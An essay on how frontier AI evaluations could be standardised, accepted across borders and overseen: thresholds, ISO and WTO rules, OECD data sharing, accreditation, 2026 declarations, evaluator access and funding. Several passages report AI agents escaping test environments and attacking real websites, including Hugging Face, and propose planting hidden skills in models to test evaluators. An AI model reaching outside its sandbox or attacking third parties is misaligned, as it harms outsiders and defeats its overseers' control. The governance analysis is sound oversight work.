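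Regulators can't always wait for better tests, and if they set no thresholds, developers will keep using their own. One compromise is to set a low threshold that triggers closer examination. If the test wrongly flags a safe model, the developer goes through an unnecessary review, which is much less serious than clearing a dangerous model. A law would also have to specify what happens when an evaluator cannot reach a conclusion. An inconclusive test will work like a pass unless the developer then has to provide more evidence or add safeguards.

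### Who should write the technical details?

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, argue that formal standards bodies such as ISO should stay away from the fastest-moving technical questions. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their case. Formal bodies have good reputations and robust procedures, but they need consensus, which is hard to reach on a subject that keeps changing. Attempts to include more people have slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that were nearly settled. ISO has faster procedures, but these are still slow compared with AI development, and they involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to capture the resulting standard.

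Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal standards bodies write higher-level standards on established matters, such as management and process, while more agile institutions, including industry consortia and government AI institutes, supply the detailed specifications. For example, a formal standard might require a developer to test for a certain risk, and a consortium might maintain the benchmark. Their evidence comes from one issue, and they don't claim that it represents all of AI governance. The argument seems at least as strong for dangerous capabilities, where the tests change quickly and much of the expertise is outside the formal bodies.

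But an agile institution can also make mistakes quickly, and some of the consortia belong to the companies that the tests are meant to check. Kalkar and colleagues argue that widespread use and professional acceptance are not enough to make a method credible, and that its credibility should depend on evidence of what it can measure, under which conditions and with what limits. As precedents, they cite American drug regulators, who expect data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose, and nuclear regulators, who compare computer models of reactor accidents with experimental results. If a regulator recognises an unvalidated AI test, other institutions may rely on its results without knowing how weak the evidence is.

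This is stricter than ISAE 3000, which lets an auditor presume that a recognised body's criteria are suitable, and stricter than the "widely recognized" test in California's AB 1405. A flawed benchmark can be widely recognised, as SWE-bench Verified was while its flawed test cases went unnoticed.

The two positions are compatible if institutions publish methods quickly but validate them before giving them official status. An agile institution could publish a new test within weeks and label it experimental. Evaluators could use it and report the results, but regulators would not accept it as proof of compliance until independent researchers had checked what the scores predict. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want requirements to phase in as methods mature, and evaluators to disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists. But there might be no approved method for the newest risks for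 years, so regulators would have to rely on experimental results and their own judgement.

### How a standard could keep up

According to Roberts and Ziosi, ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. If ISO had started an 18-month project on the day METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would finish in late December 2027. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, about ten weeks after METR's post. ARC Prize replaces its benchmark roughly once a year, so even ISO's shortest schedule is longer than the time one version stays current.

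The stable duties, such as disclosure and record-keeping, could therefore go in a main standard that changes every few years. A separate public list could name the approved version of each test, and a standing group could update that list within weeks. Paskov and colleagues proposed a group of independent researchers for this kind of work within the EU's AI institutions, and Manheim and colleagues want a similar standing board.

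Approval of each entry on the list could expire after a set period, for example a year, unless the group reviewed the evidence and renewed it. Otherwise, an outdated test stays approved until someone objects, and developers who score well on it have no reason to. But if the group missed its deadline, regulators could be left with nothing to rely on, as happened with IOSCO's 1992 endorsement of audit standards. A short grace period, during which reports had to label the old version as out of date, would reduce this risk.

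With versioning, every report would name the version of the model, the test and the harness, so readers would know what each result applies to. Nobody could present scores from different versions as a trend unless an evaluator had run both models under the same conditions.

A finding about a model would need re-evaluation after a set time and after certain events. Model updates, which Kalkar and colleagues treat as a trigger, are not enough on their own, because OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings without changing the model. New tools, memory features, access to other systems, and incidents that contradict the earlier finding should also trigger re-evaluation.

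A result at the limit of what a test can measure, such as a score of 99.9% or a time horizon of 270 hours, should trigger a review of the test. So should evidence that its questions have leaked. ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private games, because a change in the gap can mean that models have been exposed to the semi-private ones.

Repeating every test after every update would cost too much and might discourage developers from fixing small problems quickly. A standard could require a short set of screening tests for minor updates, and a full evaluation if the results changed by more than a stated amount. The standard would have to define a minor update in advance, because developers who decided for themselves would have a reason to call most of their updates minor.

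## How could one evaluation be accepted in several countries?

Developers usually release the same model in many countries at once, but no treaty obliges one country's regulator to accept an AI evaluation done for another. Other industries have partial solutions. World trade law pushes governments towards the same standards, an agreement on chemicals requires them to accept each other's laboratory data, and accreditation bodies vouch for each other's laboratories. Of these, only the chemicals agreement puts a firm duty on regulators in many countries, and it depends on government inspectors, which AI evaluation doesn't have.

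### World trade rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) tries to stop its members from using technical rules to keep out foreign products. As mentioned earlier, its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. If a government follows such a standard for a purpose like safety, its rule is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. But Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) point out in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that governments keep some flexibility over which standard they choose and how they use it.

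Another article of the agreement requires members to accept the results of each other's tests and other conformity checks whenever possible, even if the procedures differ, as long as they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. They may first ask for evidence that the foreign laboratory is competent, and accreditation is one way to provide it. A regulator that doubts an evaluator can therefore keep refusing its reports.

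The agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for it agreed on six principles for writing such standards. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years, and studied how far 260 regional trade agreements had taken the principles up. A private body for AI evaluation would have to meet them roughly as follows:

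- **Transparency:** It would publish its work programme, drafts and final texts, and give people in every WTO country time to comment. This is cheap, although the body would have to keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train models on them.
- **Openness:** Relevant bodies from every WTO member could join on equal terms. A club of established evaluators would fail.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** The process could not favour any supplier, country or region. This would be difficult to show when most of the expertise comes from a few American and British organisations.
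- **Effectiveness and relevance:** The standards would have to answer regulators' needs and keep up with the science.
- **Coherence:** The body would avoid duplicating other international standards, including whatever ISO/IEC makes of NIST's draft on AI testing.
- **Development:** It would help poorer countries take part, which for AI probably means paying for computing power as well as travel.

The United States had its own rules for "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, and Mexico wanted it to use the definition from a regional dolphin conservation agreement. The WTO Appellate Body held in *United States* (2012) that this definition was not an international standard, because the group behind it was not open to relevant bodies from all WTO members.

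In other ways the ruling helps newcomers. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on a trade law blog, notes that a body can qualify even if it has issued only one standard and mainly does other things. But the body must also be "recognized", both in fact and as legitimate, and judges may check whether it followed the six principles. A new AI body would therefore need some governments to recognize it before trade law could help it persuade the rest. The EU's condition that audit standards be generally accepted internationally poses the same problem.

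Weiss (2016) concludes from the six principles that a standard is international because of the process that produced it, not the name of the organisation. ASTM International published his article and would benefit if regulators agreed with him. His reading still seems right, and it would let a new body compete with ISO.

A body modelled on the IAASB might not be open enough, because a national organisation cannot simply join the IAASB. An AI standard-setter could keep a small drafting board but also let national bodies join as members, with the right to comment and to vote on the work programme.

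Full compliance with the six principles would achieve little on its own, partly because the agreement does not cover services. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO under the agreement in 2021, which suggests that it covers some AI rules, but it may not cover evaluations. The WTO's separate agreement on services lets countries recognise each other's licences and qualifications but does not require them to. Only governments can bring WTO cases, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. The US government only has to take "reasonable measures" to make states such as Illinois and California comply.

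### How chemical test data cross borders

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the most successful system for sharing test results. Under its 1981 decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data, if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the agreed methods, the other members must accept the data when they assess the chemical's safety. Some non-members, including India, Singapore and South Africa, have joined the system. Companies no longer have to repeat the same animal tests for each participating country, and the OECD has estimated that the system saves governments and industry over €300 million a year.

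The system has four layers:

1. Test guidelines specify how to run each test, such as the doses, the duration and what to measure. Several laboratories usually try a new method and compare results before the OECD adopts it.
2. Good laboratory practice covers how a laboratory organises and records its work. One named person is responsible for each study and writes a plan before it starts. Quality assurance staff who aren't working on the study check it, and the laboratory keeps the raw data.
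3. A national authority inspects the laboratories and audits some of their completed studies.
4. Inspectors from other countries periodically evaluate that authority, which includes watching it inspect a laboratory.

The first two layers are not enough without inspections. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had fabricated safety data on drugs and pesticides. A better test guideline would not have prevented this, because staff could have invented results that matched it. Good laboratory practice requires records that make fraud easier to detect, but inspectors still have to visit the laboratory and read them. In 1989 the OECD's members agreed on common arrangements for these inspections.

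If a Japanese regulator doubts a study from a German laboratory, it can ask the German authorities to audit that study. It relies on the German authorities because inspectors from other countries have checked how they work. Without these checks, each country would have to inspect foreign laboratories itself or repeat the tests.

Regulators in two countries can accept data from the same study and still disagree about whether to ban a chemical. Good laboratory practice also doesn't show that a study was designed to answer the right question. In the long dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, some academic scientists complained that regulators gave too much weight to industry studies because those studies followed good laboratory practice, even though their methods were not sensitive enough.

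AI evaluation could copy this division of labour. A process and reporting standard like the one described in the previous section would resemble good laboratory practice, and validated tests could gradually fill the role of the guidelines. But no American authority inspects the files of METR or most other American evaluators, so a European regulator with doubts about a report would have no American counterpart to ask.

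Regulators can take a long time to trust each other's inspections. In 1998 the European Union and the United States signed an agreement meant to let them rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. Both sides employed experienced inspectors throughout, but the FDA did not finish recognising the inspectorates of all EU countries until 2019.

### What accreditation would add

Accreditation bodies have their own system of mutual recognition. A team from other accreditation bodies visits each member, reviews its procedures and watches its assessors at work. Members that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. Two global associations ran these arrangements until January 2026, ILAC for laboratories and the IAF for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated then took over from both, though regional groups still do much of the evaluation.

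The members' promise binds the accreditation bodies, but a regulator can still ignore an accredited laboratory's report unless its own law requires otherwise. EU law requires national authorities to accept accreditation certificates from other member states' accreditation bodies if those bodies have passed peer evaluation. This would not help an AI evaluator much at present, because the AI Act doesn't require evaluators of general-purpose models to be accredited.

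Suppose an evaluator gained accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 for a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The accreditation would apply to that test and not to the evaluator's work on biology. It would show that assessors had found the staff competent, the records adequate and the method validated for its stated use. Regulators would still not know:

- whether success in the test predicts success in a real attack, since assessors can only judge the validation against what the field knows
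- whether the developer gave the evaluator enough time and access for a particular report
- whether the evaluator was independent of the developer, because a company's own laboratory can also gain accreditation if it manages the risks to its impartiality.

A developer's in-house testing team could hold the same accreditation as METR, so accreditation alone does not show that an evaluation involved outside scrutiny.

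Keeping accreditation up to date should be manageable because some accreditation bodies grant a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory change its methods within agreed limits without a new assessment each time. A harder problem is that evaluators also make broad judgements, such as METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. ISO/IEC 17029, a standard for organisations that check claims, may fit such work better than a laboratory standard.

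### The joint statements of 2026

Governments have begun to ask for common standards, but they haven't promised to accept each other's evaluations. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. It calls on:

- companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks
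- governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation
- UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds.

The first signatories were the President of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries (Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates). In October, Jefferson Public Radio, citing the Finnish foreign ministry, gave a figure of nearly 30 countries, apparently for the same statement.

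The statement is not binding. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement creates neither a UN agency nor a compulsory testing regime, and doesn't define the thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the original signatories. Not every country that refused to sign was opposed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement himself during the UK's presidency of the G20, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

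Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands has published. Five of the governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also backed the September statement. The other four were France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

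The Paris text is more useful for cross-border acceptance. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. They also committed to compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which could include a private standard. But each authority would decide separately which standards to recognise, so one country could accept a report that another rejects.

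The declaration is weaker on independent evaluation, which developers promise to support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company could probably keep its current arrangements. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said states could monitor models in different ways.

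### Secrecy, access and rivalry

A chemical safety regulator can normally read the full study. But a full report on whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon might itself be dangerous, and a government may classify parts of it. Foreign regulators would then have to trust a summary. A few cleared inspectors from partner countries could read the full report on secure premises and confirm that the summary was fair, but governments would probably give this access only to close allies. Kenya, for example, might not qualify even though it belongs to the international network of AI institutes.

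Governments can also cut off access to the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. A foreign regulator might have been unable to repeat a test during these restrictions. Any agreement to share results would need to guarantee access to the model so that regulators can check them, and the US government would have to consent.

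Rivalry between the United States and China makes a global system unlikely soon. Neither country signed the September statement or the Paris Declaration, and China does not belong to the network of institutes, according to the member list in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In September, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). But such a channel requires much less trust than letting the other side's evaluators examine an unreleased model. When a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, foreign evaluators can test the model without anyone's permission, but they still can't see how the developer trained it or what the developer has not released.

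Rival states might accept narrower arrangements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, proposed to the UN Security Council that states start with limited agreements, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (ChannelNews, 2026) reported that he also wanted evaluation systems that would let states see what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments. Accepting evaluations for that purpose would be harder than accepting them for trade, because a state could have strong reasons to hide a capability.

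Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework would be very hard to create before the United States had a domestic one. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could instead pool their economic influence to persuade the largest companies. Lametti's idea has a further advantage because many of the leading developers and evaluators are in California. If the state learned to inspect evaluators well, foreign regulators could ask it about a suspicious report, much as chemical regulators ask each other. California's carbon market has been linked with Quebec's since 2014, so the state already has experience cooperating across borders.

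### One report in three jurisdictions

Suppose in spring 2029 a nonprofit evaluator finishes a report on a large developer's newest model. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice, and the evaluator has no official status anywhere. The report contains test results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, a record of the methods and access, an audit of whether the developer followed its safety framework, and a statement of the evaluator's funding and staff ties. The developer wants to use the same report in Illinois, California and the EU.

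| | Illinois | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts it could use | The framework audit and the statement of ties; test results only as evidence that the developer ran the tests it promised | The whole report as evidence in a lawsuit; the methods record if the evaluator applies to become an IVO | The test results, methods record and statement of ties |
| What it would ask for in addition | Coverage of every duty the Act puts under audit, and evidence of the auditor's competence | Registration, if the audit covers controls needed to comply with California law | The developer's own risk assessment, and evidence that the tests apply to the model on sale in Europe |
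| Who could refuse it | No official has a stated power to reject it on filing; the Attorney General could sue and a court could find it inadequate | The Government Operations Agency could refuse designation; a court could give the report little weight | The AI Office could ask for more evidence; the Commission could order its own evaluation |

In Illinois, the report is valuable mainly for its framework audit. The EU regulator needs that part least and cares more about the test results, which Illinois may not need at all. A developer that commissioned only the legal minimum for Illinois would therefore have little to send to the EU regulator.

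The rules on independence also differ. A member of the audit team might have left the developer nine months earlier, after helping to run the controls being audited. The evaluator could truthfully answer "no" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, and Illinois's ban on financial interests might not apply. But if the work counted as a covered audit in California, assigning that person would break the state's 12-month rule. The simplest solution is to follow the strictest rule from the start, because the evaluator can't replace a team member after the work is done.

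In July the developer adds new tools to the model. Illinois calls for an annual audit of the developer's compliance, so the report might still be enough for that year, but the AI Office could reasonably ask for new tests. If the biology results also relied on classified American information, the evaluator might be unable to send them to the Commission, which would then have to accept a summary or test the model itself.

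Telling the AI Office that Illinois had already accepted the report would not help much, because filing a report there doesn't mean that an official has judged the work. A California designation would carry more weight because the agency would have examined the evaluator, though not this report.

Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States handle similar differences through a joint programme. One audit of a manufacturer covers a common core of requirements and the specific requirements of each country where the company sells its devices. The regulators also jointly assess the organisations that carry out the audits. A report on an AI evaluation could likewise have a common core covering the test results, the methods, the evaluator's access to the model and any conflicts of interest, followed by an annex for each jurisdiction. Each regulator could then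 accept the facts in the core and still decide for itself whether the model was safe enough. But Illinois, California and the Commission would first have to agree on who could produce the core and who would inspect their work.

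## What could take the place of a licensing body and an enforcement regime?

Private arrangements could do several of a licensing body's jobs reasonably well, such as testing whether evaluators are competent and making them correct their mistakes publicly. They are much less able to get an evaluator into a company that doesn't want one, or to punish an evaluator for careless work. The table compares American financial auditing with AI evaluation in November 2026.

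| Job | Financial audit | AI evaluation today | Possible substitute | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may evaluate | States license accountants; firms that audit listed companies register with the PCAOB | Each developer chooses | Accreditation or a public registry | Developers ignore it, or readers mistake registration for approval |
| Proving competence | Accountants pass exams and firms run quality controls | Reputation | Proficiency tests on models with known flaws | Evaluators learn to pass the test but still miss unknown flaws |
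| Securing access | An auditor who sees too little can refuse the clean opinion that a listed company needs | Developers grant access by contract | Standard contract terms and a right to report refusals | Developers reject the terms |
| Separating payment from findings | The client pays, but directors outside its management hire the auditor | Developers pay some evaluators and donors pay others | A pooled fund that picks and pays evaluators | A large contributor threatens to leave |
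| Inspecting work | PCAOB staff read a sample of each firm's files | Nobody does this regularly | Published working papers and repeat evaluations | Confidentiality terms keep reviewers from the evidence |
| Punishing bad work | Fines, bans and lawsuits | Damage to reputation | Loss of accreditation or contracts, and liability for false statements | Penalties come too late, or fall on organisations with no money |
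| Correcting errors | Companies restate accounts and auditors reissue reports | Voluntary corrections | A duty to publish each correction and the reason for it | Evaluators stay quiet about errors that nobody else can spot |

### Deciding who is competent

Buyers of AI evaluations mostly rely on reputation and personal contacts. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown of BABL AI named accreditation as the first thing he would build, because clients can't tell which firms can actually do the work. (Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes IVOs.)

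Incompetent evaluation can also hurt outsiders. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic's models reached the open internet in four incidents, all during evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and one of them attacked a real company's website in four runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. This is a kind of licensing by contract. A developer can introduce it quickly, but it covers only that developer's own testers, and the developer could use it to exclude an evaluator it disliked.

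An independent accreditor would be less open to that temptation. It could start by checking what can be checked now, which Kalkar and colleagues list as technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality management. They would accredit evaluators only for defined kinds of work, so one qualified to assess a classroom tutor would not automatically be accredited to test cyber capabilities. The accreditor need not be a government agency. They cite ABET, an American nonprofit that accredits engineering and computing degrees through expert peer review, with published criteria and formal appeals.

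ABET can presumably find reviewers with no stake in the university under review. This would be harder in frontier AI, where evaluators are few and, as Kalkar and colleagues note, often share professional and social networks with developers' staff. An accreditor might have to recruit some reviewers from other fields, such as forensic science.

Proficiency tests would give those reviewers better evidence than CVs. An organiser could train a model to hide a particular skill, then see which evaluators find it and which report hidden skills in models that have none. Forensic laboratories already take proficiency tests, and Kalkar and colleagues would like some of the AI tests to be disguised as ordinary work, so that evaluators can't make a special effort. This would be difficult with frontier models, because evaluators usually know whose model they are testing. Even an evaluator that found a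 planted skill might miss one that had emerged naturally in training.

A registry is cheaper than a licensing body and an enforcement regime, but it does less. It can collect evaluators' conflict-of-interest statements, complaints and corrections in one place. If it registers auditors without testing them, as California's may, a developer could advertise a "state-registered" auditor whose competence nobody has checked.

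### Access by invitation

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". These promises are the best test so far of what developers will do voluntarily.

Within weeks, developers and evaluators were arguing over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two unnamed people, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to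 redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic's rule may be a sensible precaution against leaks, but it requires new evaluators to win the company's trust before they can publish freely.

The agreements that followed differ a good deal. Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch story. On 16 November OpenAI announced assessment pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws partly on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

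| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six researchers | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Material | Internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; for others, Apollo must first involve OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
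| Publication | Anthropic may request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR's assignment at OpenAI is narrower than the one METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the pilots but objected that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Auditors in Illinois will have to check this from 2028.

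OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A written standard would remove the first defence, although OpenAI could still choose not to follow the standard.

The pilots are still worth having, since no law required OpenAI to give evaluators access. Their most useful term may be the evaluators' right to describe what they could not see. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. METR will be able to describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removals were justified. Such terms place little burden on developers, and they let readers discount a reassuring result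 based on limited evidence.

Contracts do less to address evaluators' fear of not being invited back. In the summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want companies to "let us back in".

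Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three staff for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the firings may deter other employees.

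A legal right of access would make evaluators less afraid, because they would no longer need an invitation. Kalkar and colleagues also want an independent way to settle disputes. Before testing began, the evaluator would list the information it needed, the company could offer alternatives, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large platforms. Transluce, by comparison, can take a dispute only to OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an evaluator still couldn't get what it needed, Kalkar and colleagues would let it report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

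### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. The evaluators' open letter had asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars auditors from selling certain services to their audit clients.

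Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. This removes one source of pressure, but Transluce's staff must still be paid with money from elsewhere. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes charitable support as too unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

Under one proposal, the leading developers would each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time of the proposal. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

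A voluntary fund lasts only as long as its members keep paying. For example, Meta initially committed $130 million over six years to an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Evaluators paid in this way might become more cautious as the money ran out.

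Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fee that rises with the complexity of the evaluation. A fund administrator would invite bids from evaluators, compare prices only among those that met its quality requirements, and pay the chosen evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work. Evaluators would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would keep a protected reserve for repeat evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto these.

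A licensing body and an enforcement regime would need new legislation. A regulator that already has authority over developers could instead ask for a smaller power, modelled on one held by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The Authority can require an independent expert to review a financial firm. The firm pays for the review, and the Authority can appoint the expert itself.

### Checking the work and correcting it

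PCAOB inspectors read auditors' private files, but AI evaluators could publish much of theirs, except where the evidence is dangerous or confidential. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated revisions to the report, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what METR thought of the report it first received. A standard could require evaluators to publish both versions and describe the differences whenever they change their conclusions after hearing from the developer.

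Someone with permission to read the full file has to check the riskiest tests. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that attracted credible complaints. Reviewers would accept the work, accept it with corrections, or find it seriously deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense.

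A private accreditor could run similar reviews, but only if the evaluators' contracts allowed it. A contract seen by Reuters lets the developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information, and similar terms could also deny a reviewer access. Standard contracts should therefore let the accreditor's reviewers read the evaluator's file under the same duty of confidentiality as the evaluator. They should also require the developer to keep the tested version of the model available for a set period, because otherwise nobody can repeat the evaluation.

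Some of this could start without a new institution. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of audit quality and to make the results public. The funders would have to accept that some studies might embarrass evaluators they support.

### Punishing bad work without a regulator

An accreditor's main penalty is to withdraw its approval, which hurts only if customers care about it. Governments could strengthen the penalty by refusing to buy models that lack an accredited evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. Such rules would affect only developers that want government contracts, and purchasing officials may check that a certificate exists without reading the report behind it.

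Insurers have a financial reason to care about the quality of an AI evaluation only if they would have to pay for the harm the AI causes. Koivula and Tlaie suggest lower premiums for companies with credible evaluations, but they expect this to be difficult because AI could cause losses in many countries at once. They think strong liability laws are needed as well. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, which would remove their reason to care about evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly.

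The contract between developer and evaluator is a poor way to punish leniency, because a developer that wanted a lenient evaluator is unlikely to sue it. But in many countries, people who relied on a false statement can sue, and authorities can often act against deceptive business claims. A court would struggle to decide whether an evaluator had tried hard enough to draw out a hidden capability, but could more easily decide whether it had the three weeks of access its report claimed. A standard should therefore require evaluators to sign specific statements about their time, access, funding and staff ties.

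Too much liability could drive away good evaluators, particularly small nonprofits. Fathom says the question of who is liable when an evaluated system causes harm is almost entirely unresolved, and Brown wants specialist insurance for the profession. The draft "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act" would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Such a rule would largely shield merely careless evaluators from lawsuits, so the licensing authority would have to catch carelessness itself.

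Regulators with strong powers can also be reluctant to use them. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for fear of leaving too few. AI evaluation is even more concentrated. A regulator might hesitate to suspend one of the few organisations able to test a frontier model, so it would also need smaller penalties, such as a temporary ban on new work.

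### Rival designs for an overseer

Several groups have proposed bodies that would combine some of these jobs. Most of these proposals would let developers choose their evaluators, so the proposals are open to Scholl's objection that developers will pick whoever meets the minimum fastest and most cheaply.

The objection is most damaging to proposals for licensed private regulators. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, an academic, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a version in which a government would set the outcomes and require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private firms, which would compete to find the best methods. Fathom's version is voluntary and offers developers partial protection from liability if a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) certifies them. The government could revoke the licence of a firm that failed to secure the required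 outcomes.

Revoking licences might work for common harms, but it would probably come too late for rare disasters. Scholl observes that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could at least impose penalties, whereas Fathom's IVOs could punish a developer only by giving up their own income. But a private regulator that fined its clients might soon lose them to a more lenient rival.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with the government having the final say over its standards. Developers could still choose their auditors, but inspecting those auditors would address much of Scholl's objection, since inspection seems to have improved financial audits, where companies also choose their auditors. Evaluators would still have a reason to do only enough to satisfy the inspectors, so the inspectors would need to be good at recognising weak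 tests.

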